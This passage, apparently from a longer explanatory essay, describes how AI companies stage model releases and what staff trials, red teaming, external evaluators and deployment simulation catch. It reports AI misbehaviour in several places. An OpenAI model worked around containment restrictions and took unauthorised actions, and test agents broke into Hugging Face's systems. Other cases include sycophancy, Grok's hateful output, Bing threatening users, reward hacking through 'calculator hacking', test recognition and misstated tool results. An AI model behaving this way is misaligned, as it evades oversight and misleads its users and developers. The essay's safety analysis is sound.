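# Staged releases of AI models and the speed of safety learning

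## How a model update reaches its users

In a staged release, a company gives a new or changed AI model to a small group first and to larger groups later, deciding before each expansion whether to continue. The company's own staff usually get the model first, then outside specialists and a few partner organisations, then a small share of ordinary users, then everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use some version of this process, though the order and length of the stages vary between releases.

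The idea came from web software, where engineers send a new version of a service to a few users before the rest. They called this a canary release, after the canaries that miners carried underground to warn of toxic gas (*Canary Release*, 2014). Accounts of staged releases for AI models usually start with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in four sizes, smallest first, between February and November 2019. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that the nine months were meant to allow time to study the risks and let the public adapt.

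### What counts as an update

A model update is any change to what a company serves its users. The obvious case is a change to the weights, the numbers inside the model that are set by training. But a chat assistant also has a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation), default settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers, and software that stores and forwards the conversation. Changing any of these can alter the answers even if the weights stay the same.

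Anthropic had three such cases within two months in the spring of 2026, all in Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers first lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut delays, and users complained that the product had become less intelligent. Then a change meant to save money on resumed sessions had a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The third change added two sentences to the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After release, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing prompt lines one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. The company withdrew the two sentences four days after releasing them.

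Three per cent on one test is modest compared with how far Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, went wrong in July 2025. Over a weekend xAI added a system prompt instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI later gave a somewhat different explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that a change to surrounding code had brought obsolete instructions back into use for 16 hours. Outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed, but in both accounts the problem was in the instructions.

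A prompt line has this reach because the model receives it every time, so it affects answers to questions its writer never considered. It is also very easy to change. New weights need a training run and a team, but in February 2025 a single xAI employee changed Grok's prompt to tell it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that users spotted the line in the published prompt and xAI removed it. A company that examines new weights for weeks but approves prompt edits in an afternoon leaves a large gap in its review process.

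### One update, stage by stage

Suppose a company wants its chat assistant to give shorter answers and handle long documents better. It is about to release a new model, but in long conversations the model sometimes loses track of what the user said near the start. For example, a user mentions a nut allergy in her third message, and forty messages later the model suggests a cake with ground almonds.

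An update begins with training, when engineers produce several variants and the research lead picks one as the candidate model, the version the company is considering for release. At this stage, only the research team has seen the candidate, and the only data on it are training measurements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them. The combined model can therefore behave in ways that didn't appear when each adjustment was tested alone.

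The candidate then goes through offline evaluations, which are test runs on prepared inputs without real users. Automatic graders score its mathematics, coding, conversational manner and refusals of dangerous requests. Researchers read the scores, and on some tests a bad enough score blocks the release. In spring 2025, OpenAI's blocking safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch, and promised to change this. The fictional candidate passes every test because the prepared conversations are short.

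Some companies add a deployment simulation at this point. Engineers take past conversations, cut each off after a user's message and let the candidate model write the next reply, which no user sees. Researchers then count the bad replies and can hold the candidate back. A sample with enough long conversations might well turn up the almond cake, but the fictional company has not built such a system.

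Next, the staff use the candidate in their daily work. The company logs their sessions and collects their complaints, and a product or safety lead decides whether to continue. These employees write code and memos, so this stage does not test everyday requests such as recipes. Staff access is no longer a formality. Anthropic recently delayed the full internal deployment of one of its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

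Expert testing overlaps with staff use. Specialists inside and outside the company attack the candidate, a practice called red teaming, while people who know the intended behaviour well talk to it and judge whether it feels right. Both groups write up their findings, often without numbers, and whoever approves the launch has to weigh those findings against numerical test scores.

In early access, people or organisations chosen by the company use the candidate before general release. The company learns from its logs and from whatever participants choose to report. Google began with early access for Gemini 4 Argon and withheld the model from the public at first, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting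 security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access to all approved customers of its security programme over some weeks. The company does not always choose the participants alone. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cited a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6.

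Ordinary users first receive the new version through a canary release or an A/B test. Both give it to only some users, and people often confuse them. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary release as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. Engineers compare the canary with the unchanged rest of the service, watching for crashes, errors and slow responses, and an automatic rule can stop the release. An A/B test assigns users at random to the old or new version to compare measured outcomes, such as thumbs-up ratings or how often people come back. *Canary Release* advises keeping the two separate, partly because a canary should finish in minutes or hours, while an A/B test can need days to gather enough data. In the fictional case, the canary shows no errors because the server returns a recipe containing almonds without any technical fault. The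 A/B test runs for a week, and its users like the shorter answers. Product managers recommend going ahead, much as OpenAI went ahead in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users.

A traffic ramp follows, in which the new version serves a growing share of requests: 1%, 10%, 50%, then 100%. The company waits a day at each step before widening exposure, and this fixed wait is called a soak period. Each step is also a release gate, where a person or a rule must approve the new version before more users get it. Approval is sometimes withheld. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

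At 100% the update is in general release, and the company monitors it through support tickets, public posts and, where its privacy rules allow, automatic scans of conversations. Five days later a support worker connects three complaints about allergies. If early access and the A/B test each took a week and the ramp took four days, 23 days have passed since the first customer could have encountered the flaw. The time from first exposure to recognition that something is wrong is called the detection lag. The team then checks the flaw's prevalence, the share of conversations in which it occurs, and finds it low. The head of product still orders a rollback, which returns users to the previous version. Rollbacks take time at scale. For example, OpenAI needed around 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, and changed the system prompt in the meantime to soften the effect.

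### Why real use shows what tests miss

Test writers have to think of a failure before they can test for it. Google's engineers make a similar point about ordinary software, where tests never cover every situation and the test environment never quite matches the live one. The problem is worse for language models, because users may type anything and a wrong answer can look just like a right one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that test writers tend to choose situations in which a known problem has already occurred, so their results can be a poor guide to how often it occurs elsewhere.

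Faults that emerge only over long sessions are also hard to catch. The bug that discarded Claude's reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it then got slightly worse with every turn. Human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own staff all missed it, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause. When a model works alone for hours, each step can look acceptable while the outcome does not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this sort that existing evaluations had missed and that were found through limited use by staff.

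Such models also depend on outside tools. One programming task may involve hundreds of calls to other software, and each result depends on the state of the files, the network and chance failures. A tester can hold these conditions fixed, which makes the test less realistic, or run the candidate model on live systems, which may be dangerous.

Users also change how they use a model, and last year's conversations, even when engineers replay them faithfully, reflect only how people used it then. Some users deliberately provoke bad behavior. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into worse statements, and in 2016 Twitter users did the same to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Most people change more innocently, by bringing harder work to a more capable model or finding a use its makers had not planned for. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than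 they had a year earlier.

Finally, models have become good at recognising tests. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test or from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic as a test, and nearly 100% of the material in some traditional evaluations built mostly from synthetic examples. This does not prove that the model behaves better when it detects a test, since it was only asked to tell the two apart, but it makes good behaviour on those evaluations weaker evidence than it looks. Many of OpenAI's tests draw on real conversations, and the company says those tests do not have this problem.

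Offline evaluation is still necessary. A tester can ask a model for help with a biological weapon a thousand times in an afternoon, and no sensible company would wait for users to make such requests to find out how the model responds.

### Limiting harm and producing knowledge

One purpose of staging is to limit harm, because a flaw that reaches 1% of users hurts fewer people than one that reaches all of them. The other is to inform the next decision. A cautious stage often doesn't serve both purposes, though people tend to assume it does.

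In *SQR*, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) analyzed the conflict at LinkedIn, which was then running more than 5,000 experiments a year. If a share *q* of traffic gets the new version and the rest gets the old one, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is smallest at an even split. For the same total traffic, the variance at 5% is about 5.3 times as large as at 50%, so the margin of error is about 2.3 times as wide. Yet LinkedIn's teams were waiting almost as long at 5% (about six days) as at 50% (about six and a half). Xu and colleagues concluded that the early steps exist to contain damage, that nobody should wait there for statistically significant results, and that teams should move to the even split as soon as the risk looks small.

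A small stage can do more harm than a large one. In their example, a change cuts revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of traffic for two weeks would provide too little data to detect the loss, yet would expose the equivalent of 1.4 days of full traffic. Testing it on 50% for two days would detect the loss and expose the equivalent of only one day.

AI developers cannot simply copy this advice. LinkedIn's losses can be added together, and no single one hurts anybody badly. If a model encourages one person to harm himself, no later gain in precision makes up for it, so there is a strong case for keeping early groups small even when developers learn little from them. How much they learn depends on the flaw. OpenAI learned a great deal from its limited staff trial because the failures were conspicuous and the company was watching closely. A small group cannot provide evidence about failures that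 are rare or slow to develop, or that arise only among people unlike its members, as when vetted security professionals test a model that lonely teenagers will also use.

How much the stages catch is therefore an open question, and the answer will differ between a crash, which a canary release can reveal within minutes, and a behavior problem that appears only after forty messages.

The other open question is whether the stages set the pace of safety research. Safety learning means finding out how a model fails, why, and whether a fix works. Some of it depends on deployment evidence, which is what people learn from a model's real use, inside or outside the company. If every fix has to pass the same gates as the update that caused the problem, the release cadence, or how often new versions reach users, could limit how many ideas researchers can test in real use. At LinkedIn, releasing website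 changes in four steps of about six days each took nearly a month. But the research itself may be the main source of delay. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. Where that holds, faster approval would mostly deliver the next model before anyone had understood the last one. Researchers also disagree about how much safety work needs a public release.

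## Staff use, expert testers and early-access partners

A few dozen people can find failures that thousands of automated tests miss, because they can decide what to try next. A tester who gets an odd answer can ask follow-up questions, make the task harder and keep probing for hours. People who used the previous model every day may also sense that something is off before anyone has a test for it, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o.

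Anthropic had specialists test Claude Mythos 5.2 on two demanding scientific tasks, with 16 participants in each. The model, released in November 2026, had looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card, the technical report that developers publish with a new model. The model was good at searching the literature and at computational analysis, but it cited papers that were only superficially relevant to the question and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Only someone who knows the field would notice these faults, and an automatic check that the papers existed would have missed them.

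Such observations are hard to turn into a decision. Thirteen of the 16 people on the biology task (81%) said they could not have finished it in 16 hours without the model. But all 16 were guessing how they would have managed alone, and with so small a group, the share among similar specialists could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 93%. Graders thought reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that it was unclear how high a number would have changed the decision.

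Surveys have similar problems. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited a survey of model use in its argument about the dangers of automating AI research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, reviewed the report in May and thought the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Staff are also unusual users, because they know how the model tends to behave and their software may differ from customers' software, as it did for some Anthropic employees using Claude Code.

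### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI described what it had learned from giving some of its staff limited access to a new general-purpose model and monitoring what the model did. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

To pursue its assigned goals, the model sometimes worked around restrictions meant to contain it and took unauthorised actions. The company paused access to the model. Existing evaluations had missed this behaviour partly because they suited models that worked for shorter periods.

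Its researchers then turned the incidents into new evaluations that try to provoke the same kinds of failure in runs as long as those in real use. They also found that the failures were partly caused by the model getting worse at remembering its instructions as a run went on. When they trained it to remember them better, it stayed within bounds for longer. Engineers built a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions and can pause the work and prompt the user to review it. Users also got better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

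Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by reconstructing a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. The replays were imperfect because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour and engineers could not rebuild every environment exactly. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting them to interrupt legitimate work less often.

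This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not disclose how many people took part, how many sessions they ran or how many of those went wrong, before or after the changes. "Considerably more" could describe an improvement from 10% to 40% or from 60% to 95%. The replay also used incidents that the engineers already knew about when they built the safeguards, so it was an easier test than an unfamiliar failure would be. A few quiet weeks are hard to interpret without knowing how much staff used the model.

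Even so, OpenAI completed a full round of safety learning, from failure to tested fix, without public users. Anyone who argues that safety research has to wait for public releases needs to explain why this case is unusual. One answer is that the users and the engineers worked for the same company, so the engineers could see everything the model did. Privacy rules and contracts often prevent that with outside users.

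### Volunteers, evaluators and chosen customers

Different forms of early access outside the company produce different evidence. In an opt-in alpha test, users volunteer to try a version they know is unfinished. The company sees a fairly wide range of everyday requests, but the volunteers tend to be enthusiasts who forgive mistakes and know how to work around them. Outside evaluators have a limited time to answer a specific question, such as whether the model can carry out a cyberattack. Selected organisations use the model for their own work, so they may have it for months, but they observe its behaviour only incidentally.

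On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a selected group of technology and security firms in a programme called Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic limited the release because it feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. The participants named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Google. They were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. Access was by invitation only, and Anthropic had no plan to make the model generally available, according to documents quoted by the software vendor WaveSpeed. Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing* reported a contribution from Anthropic of up to $100 million in usage credits.

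Eight weeks later, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. This count of bugs in other people's software does not measure how often the model exceeded its instructions or gave bad advice. The trial did not end in a general release. The next version, Mythos 5, also went only to vetted partners. Notices in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that they lost access until the US government lifted export controls and approved its return for a set of American organisations.

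OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a much shorter early-access stage, at least for most of its capabilities. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, the highest level in its safety policy. It expanded safety testing and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed the rating. The model's full cyber capabilities went to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that they included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to monitor how the model performed with them and widen access once it was confident that the restrictions were well calibrated, but it gave no date.

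OpenAI widened access to the ordinary version faster. On 3 September it went to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's controlled-access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days may be enough to find a filter that blocks too much, but they are hardly enough to find a problem that builds up over weeks of use, and certainly not to retrain the model to fix it.

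Most of the changes that OpenAI described came from earlier stages. In July, agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how researchers used the hardest tasks from that test to build a new one, which gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. With production safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. OpenAI also added live monitoring, which it warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These figures are the company's own measurements, but they are an improvement on the July account, which gave none.

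Selected customers often use a different configuration from the public. Astra's cyber testers had capabilities that the default version withholds. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Anthropic's Fable 5.2, with more permissive safeguards. If a security engineer at a bank uses the permissive version for a month without trouble, that is some evidence about the underlying model, but almost none about whether the stricter version will refuse a reasonable question from a nurse or whether its filters will stop a determined criminal.

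### When findings reach the developer

A finding can change a release only if it arrives early enough to act on. According to Sato, who answered questions about METR's evaluation of GPT-5 on the forum LessWrong, METR shared an interim report with OpenAI on 1 August 2025. OpenAI released the model six days later, on 7 August. That left time to postpone the launch or tighten a filter, but fixing any flaw that needed new training would have delayed the release.

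METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 had similar constraints. Anthropic gave METR access over 10 business days, and METR ran five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research. METR (2026) called the work preliminary and did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic reviewed and edited the summary for its system card, so it must have had the findings before release. METR approved the final wording. This arrangement is reasonable for checking facts, but readers cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

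Government testers are another possible source of early findings. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Two years later it was still hard to learn what such testing involved. When Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about government testing of Astra, he called it a "standard testing process" and declined to describe it.

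Test results remain hard to interpret even when testers have more time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings that testers chose. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They initially had two days and eventually six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that there was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Their findings may well be right, but six days was not enough to check everything by hand.

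Companies sometimes receive a warning in time and do not act on it. In November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sydney was misbehaving and had been rude to him. About eleven weeks later, on 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot. Within days it was insulting and threatening users, and the company limited the length of conversations. Microsoft told reporters that Sydney was the codename of an older chat feature it had tested in India, which left open whether the complaint concerned the same model. In 2024, after first denying it, Microsoft acknowledged to the New York Times that a small test had included an early version of GPT-4, the model behind the new Bing.

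The forum post is good evidence that a limited test had exposed hostile behaviour before the launch, but it does not prove that anyone responsible for the launch saw the complaint, or that every version tested in India behaved this way. A public support forum is a poor place for a safety report. A company that runs a limited test needs someone who reads the complaints and can delay the next stage. Otherwise, the test will mainly reduce the number of people the model upsets.

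### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly followed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The evaluators were to work almost like employees, observing training and talking to staff. Earlier evaluators had mostly sent questions to a finished model. Later that month the leading American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

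Anthropic went further than OpenAI in the months that followed. By 15 October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings on risk but could require narrow redactions. METR could criticise these redactions publicly as long as it did not reveal the redacted content. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, got much less access and needed approval to publish.

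METR published its findings on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work with internal test scores, training data and staff interviews. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic treats two years' worth of progress in one year as a threshold for stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It published that conclusion 113 days after 15 July.

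*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said the deleted details could help other developers speed up their AI research. That is a serious reason, but it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets, and outsiders have to take METR's word that the redactions were compatible with its conclusions.

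Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days later. An outside finding had finally arrived before a release, but Anthropic still made the decision alone, concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could not be confident of this after METR's report. The case is less clear than his objection suggests, because METR's estimate concerned a stronger internal model. Mowshowitz considers that model close in capability to the internal model behind Mythos 5.2, but the version of the latter that METR had received was also better at AI research than the released one.

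OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four organisations on 16 November. METR would examine alignment and monitoring during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would analyse training runs mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The other two were Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce.

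Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, published detailed terms for its access to OpenAI's models in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff would have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI had not released, and could read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI had to approve the staff involved and any request for further access, and it could ask for redactions. Transluce states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. The agreement bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce finds a flaw in an unreleased model, OpenAI and a safety committee of its foundation's board can learn of it in time to act, but the public must wait at least until the model is released.

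Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months. They would study whether models try to undermine their own oversight during training, tests and internal use, the sort of question OpenAI's staff trial had raised. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI could withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to hide data merely because they were unfavourable. The evaluators could speak only with approved employees.

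Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this last limit was serious because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. She also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak with other staff, that no industry standard existed yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time. But employees had reason to be cautious about talking to assessors. In October OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

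In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. That seems right, given what Transluce wrote about its access. Anthropic's programme has weaknesses too. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators had publicly argued against such commercial ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

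By early December the Apollo pilot was in difficulty. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that, with such limited access, Apollo might be unable to conclude definitively whether the models work against their users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

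## Replaying past conversations with the new model

Early testers, such as staff and vetted partners, send a model only a narrow range of requests. Deployment simulation replays ordinary users' past requests to the new model, so a company can observe the model in hundreds of thousands of everyday situations without exposing anyone to it.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested the method at length. They used it to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with real conversations after release. Researchers can check a forecast of 40 harassing replies per 100,000 against later conversations and find it wrong, which they can't do with an ordinary safety test's score on a fixed set of prompts.

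### From an old conversation to a forecast

Engineers first pick user messages at random from recent conversations, which avoids the bias of tests built around known problems. For each message, they delete everything after it and call what remains the prefix.

The candidate then writes one reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to the live service. Researchers run an automated audit over the replies to find kinds of misbehaviour missing from their list, and add them. They then write and freeze the instructions for a grading model that labels each reply. The share of replies that the grader flags in a category is the forecast of that category's prevalence, which the company can use in deciding whether to release the model.

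After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model. They check whether they overlooked an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate rose or fell as expected, and how close the forecast was. They keep the grader the same because a stricter one could make the model look worse than forecast when it was not.

In a replay, the fictional company's assistant might have suggested the almond cake, but someone would have had to notice the mistake. OpenAI's list has no category for forgetting what a user said, and OpenAI audited only for new forms of misalignment, such as deception.

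Shadow traffic is a similar technique in which engineers copy live requests to the candidate as they arrive. The current model answers the user, and engineers log the candidate's answer. The requests are up to date and the candidate runs on the live system, so engineers can also see whether it is fast enough under real load. Stored conversations are easier to reuse, because a team can run the same sample through several candidates, or through one candidate before and after a fix. With either technique, the user's next message responds to the current model, not the candidate. It is also unsafe to give the candidate working tools, because both models might act on the same request and book a customer two plane tickets.

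### What OpenAI forecast

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the users had allowed OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, employees, outside software developers, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe only part of what people do with these models.

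The grader, itself an OpenAI model, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, for example falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the result of a search.

The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests, which cover nine of the content categories and use real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The second assumed that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model.

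The researchers publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. After the model's release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective. After seeing the GPT-5.4 results, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the simpler forecasts. Both corrections made their own method look worse.

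### Large changes and small ones

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes in a rate. When the actual rate for a content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, replay was correct for 84% of changes that large.

The 92% figure is 12 of 13 cases pooled over three releases, and only four of the 13 concern GPT-5.4. A forum version of OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, presents the figure as a result of the GPT-5.4 study. The Decoder reported that the simulation had predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, without mentioning that the figure covers only large changes. Across changes of every size, replay predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging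 prompts did so in 16. Three of the older tests' misses concern extremism, where the tests found no failures in any of the models and so gave no direction, which is a different weakness from giving the wrong one.

The forecasts of actual rates were usually close. According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so anyone who repeated last month's rates would probably get a high correlation too.

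On the score registered in advance, which penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed count, replay beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4 but did no better on average (p = 0.66). It did beat forecasts from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat that as confirmation because they had corrected the figures after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones registered before release, had not significantly beaten either alternative.

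A few categories show where the method succeeded and failed. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what the model's reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
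| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Dishonesty about tools tripled. Replay forecast the increase almost exactly, while assuming no change would have missed it. The rate of fabricated facts rose only modestly, but replay forecast less than half the actual rate, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. These two categories moved the overall score by almost equal amounts in opposite directions, so the verdict on replay depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour.

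Williams and colleagues found that replay did better than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. They attribute this to a constant bias in the simulation, which matters most when little else is changing. The explanation is plausible, but a company deciding on a release does not yet know which rates will change. If it assumes no change, it can never predict an increase. On this evidence, a forecast of a sharp increase is a good reason to investigate a candidate before release, while a forecast of a low rate is only weak reassurance.

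### Calculator hacking

The most instructive failure began with GPT-5.1, which had learned to use its web browser for arithmetic while behaving as though it had looked something up. OpenAI's researchers named this calculator hacking and classed it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what its trainers wanted. It was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations during the period.

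The researchers used GPT-5.1 to replay GPT-5's past conversations, and their audit of the results found the habit. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before releasing the model. The earlier conversations contained no examples of the habit, since GPT-5 did not have it, but ordinary requests were enough to bring it out in GPT-5.1. Nobody had thought to write a test for it. However, this is one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

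The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, well below the 11.0 that OpenAI had measured for GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the GPT-5.2 rate. A manager relying on the forecast would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

To find out why, the researchers separated two sources of error. The simulated environment may differ from the live service, for example in how it handles the browser. The old prefixes may also differ from the conversations that people go on to have with the new model. After release, engineers can separate these errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The prefixes are then right by construction, so any remaining gap between replay and reality comes from the environment. The difference between replaying GPT-5.2's conversations and replaying GPT-5.4's, with the same model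 writing the replies, comes from the prefixes. As ratios, the two multiply:

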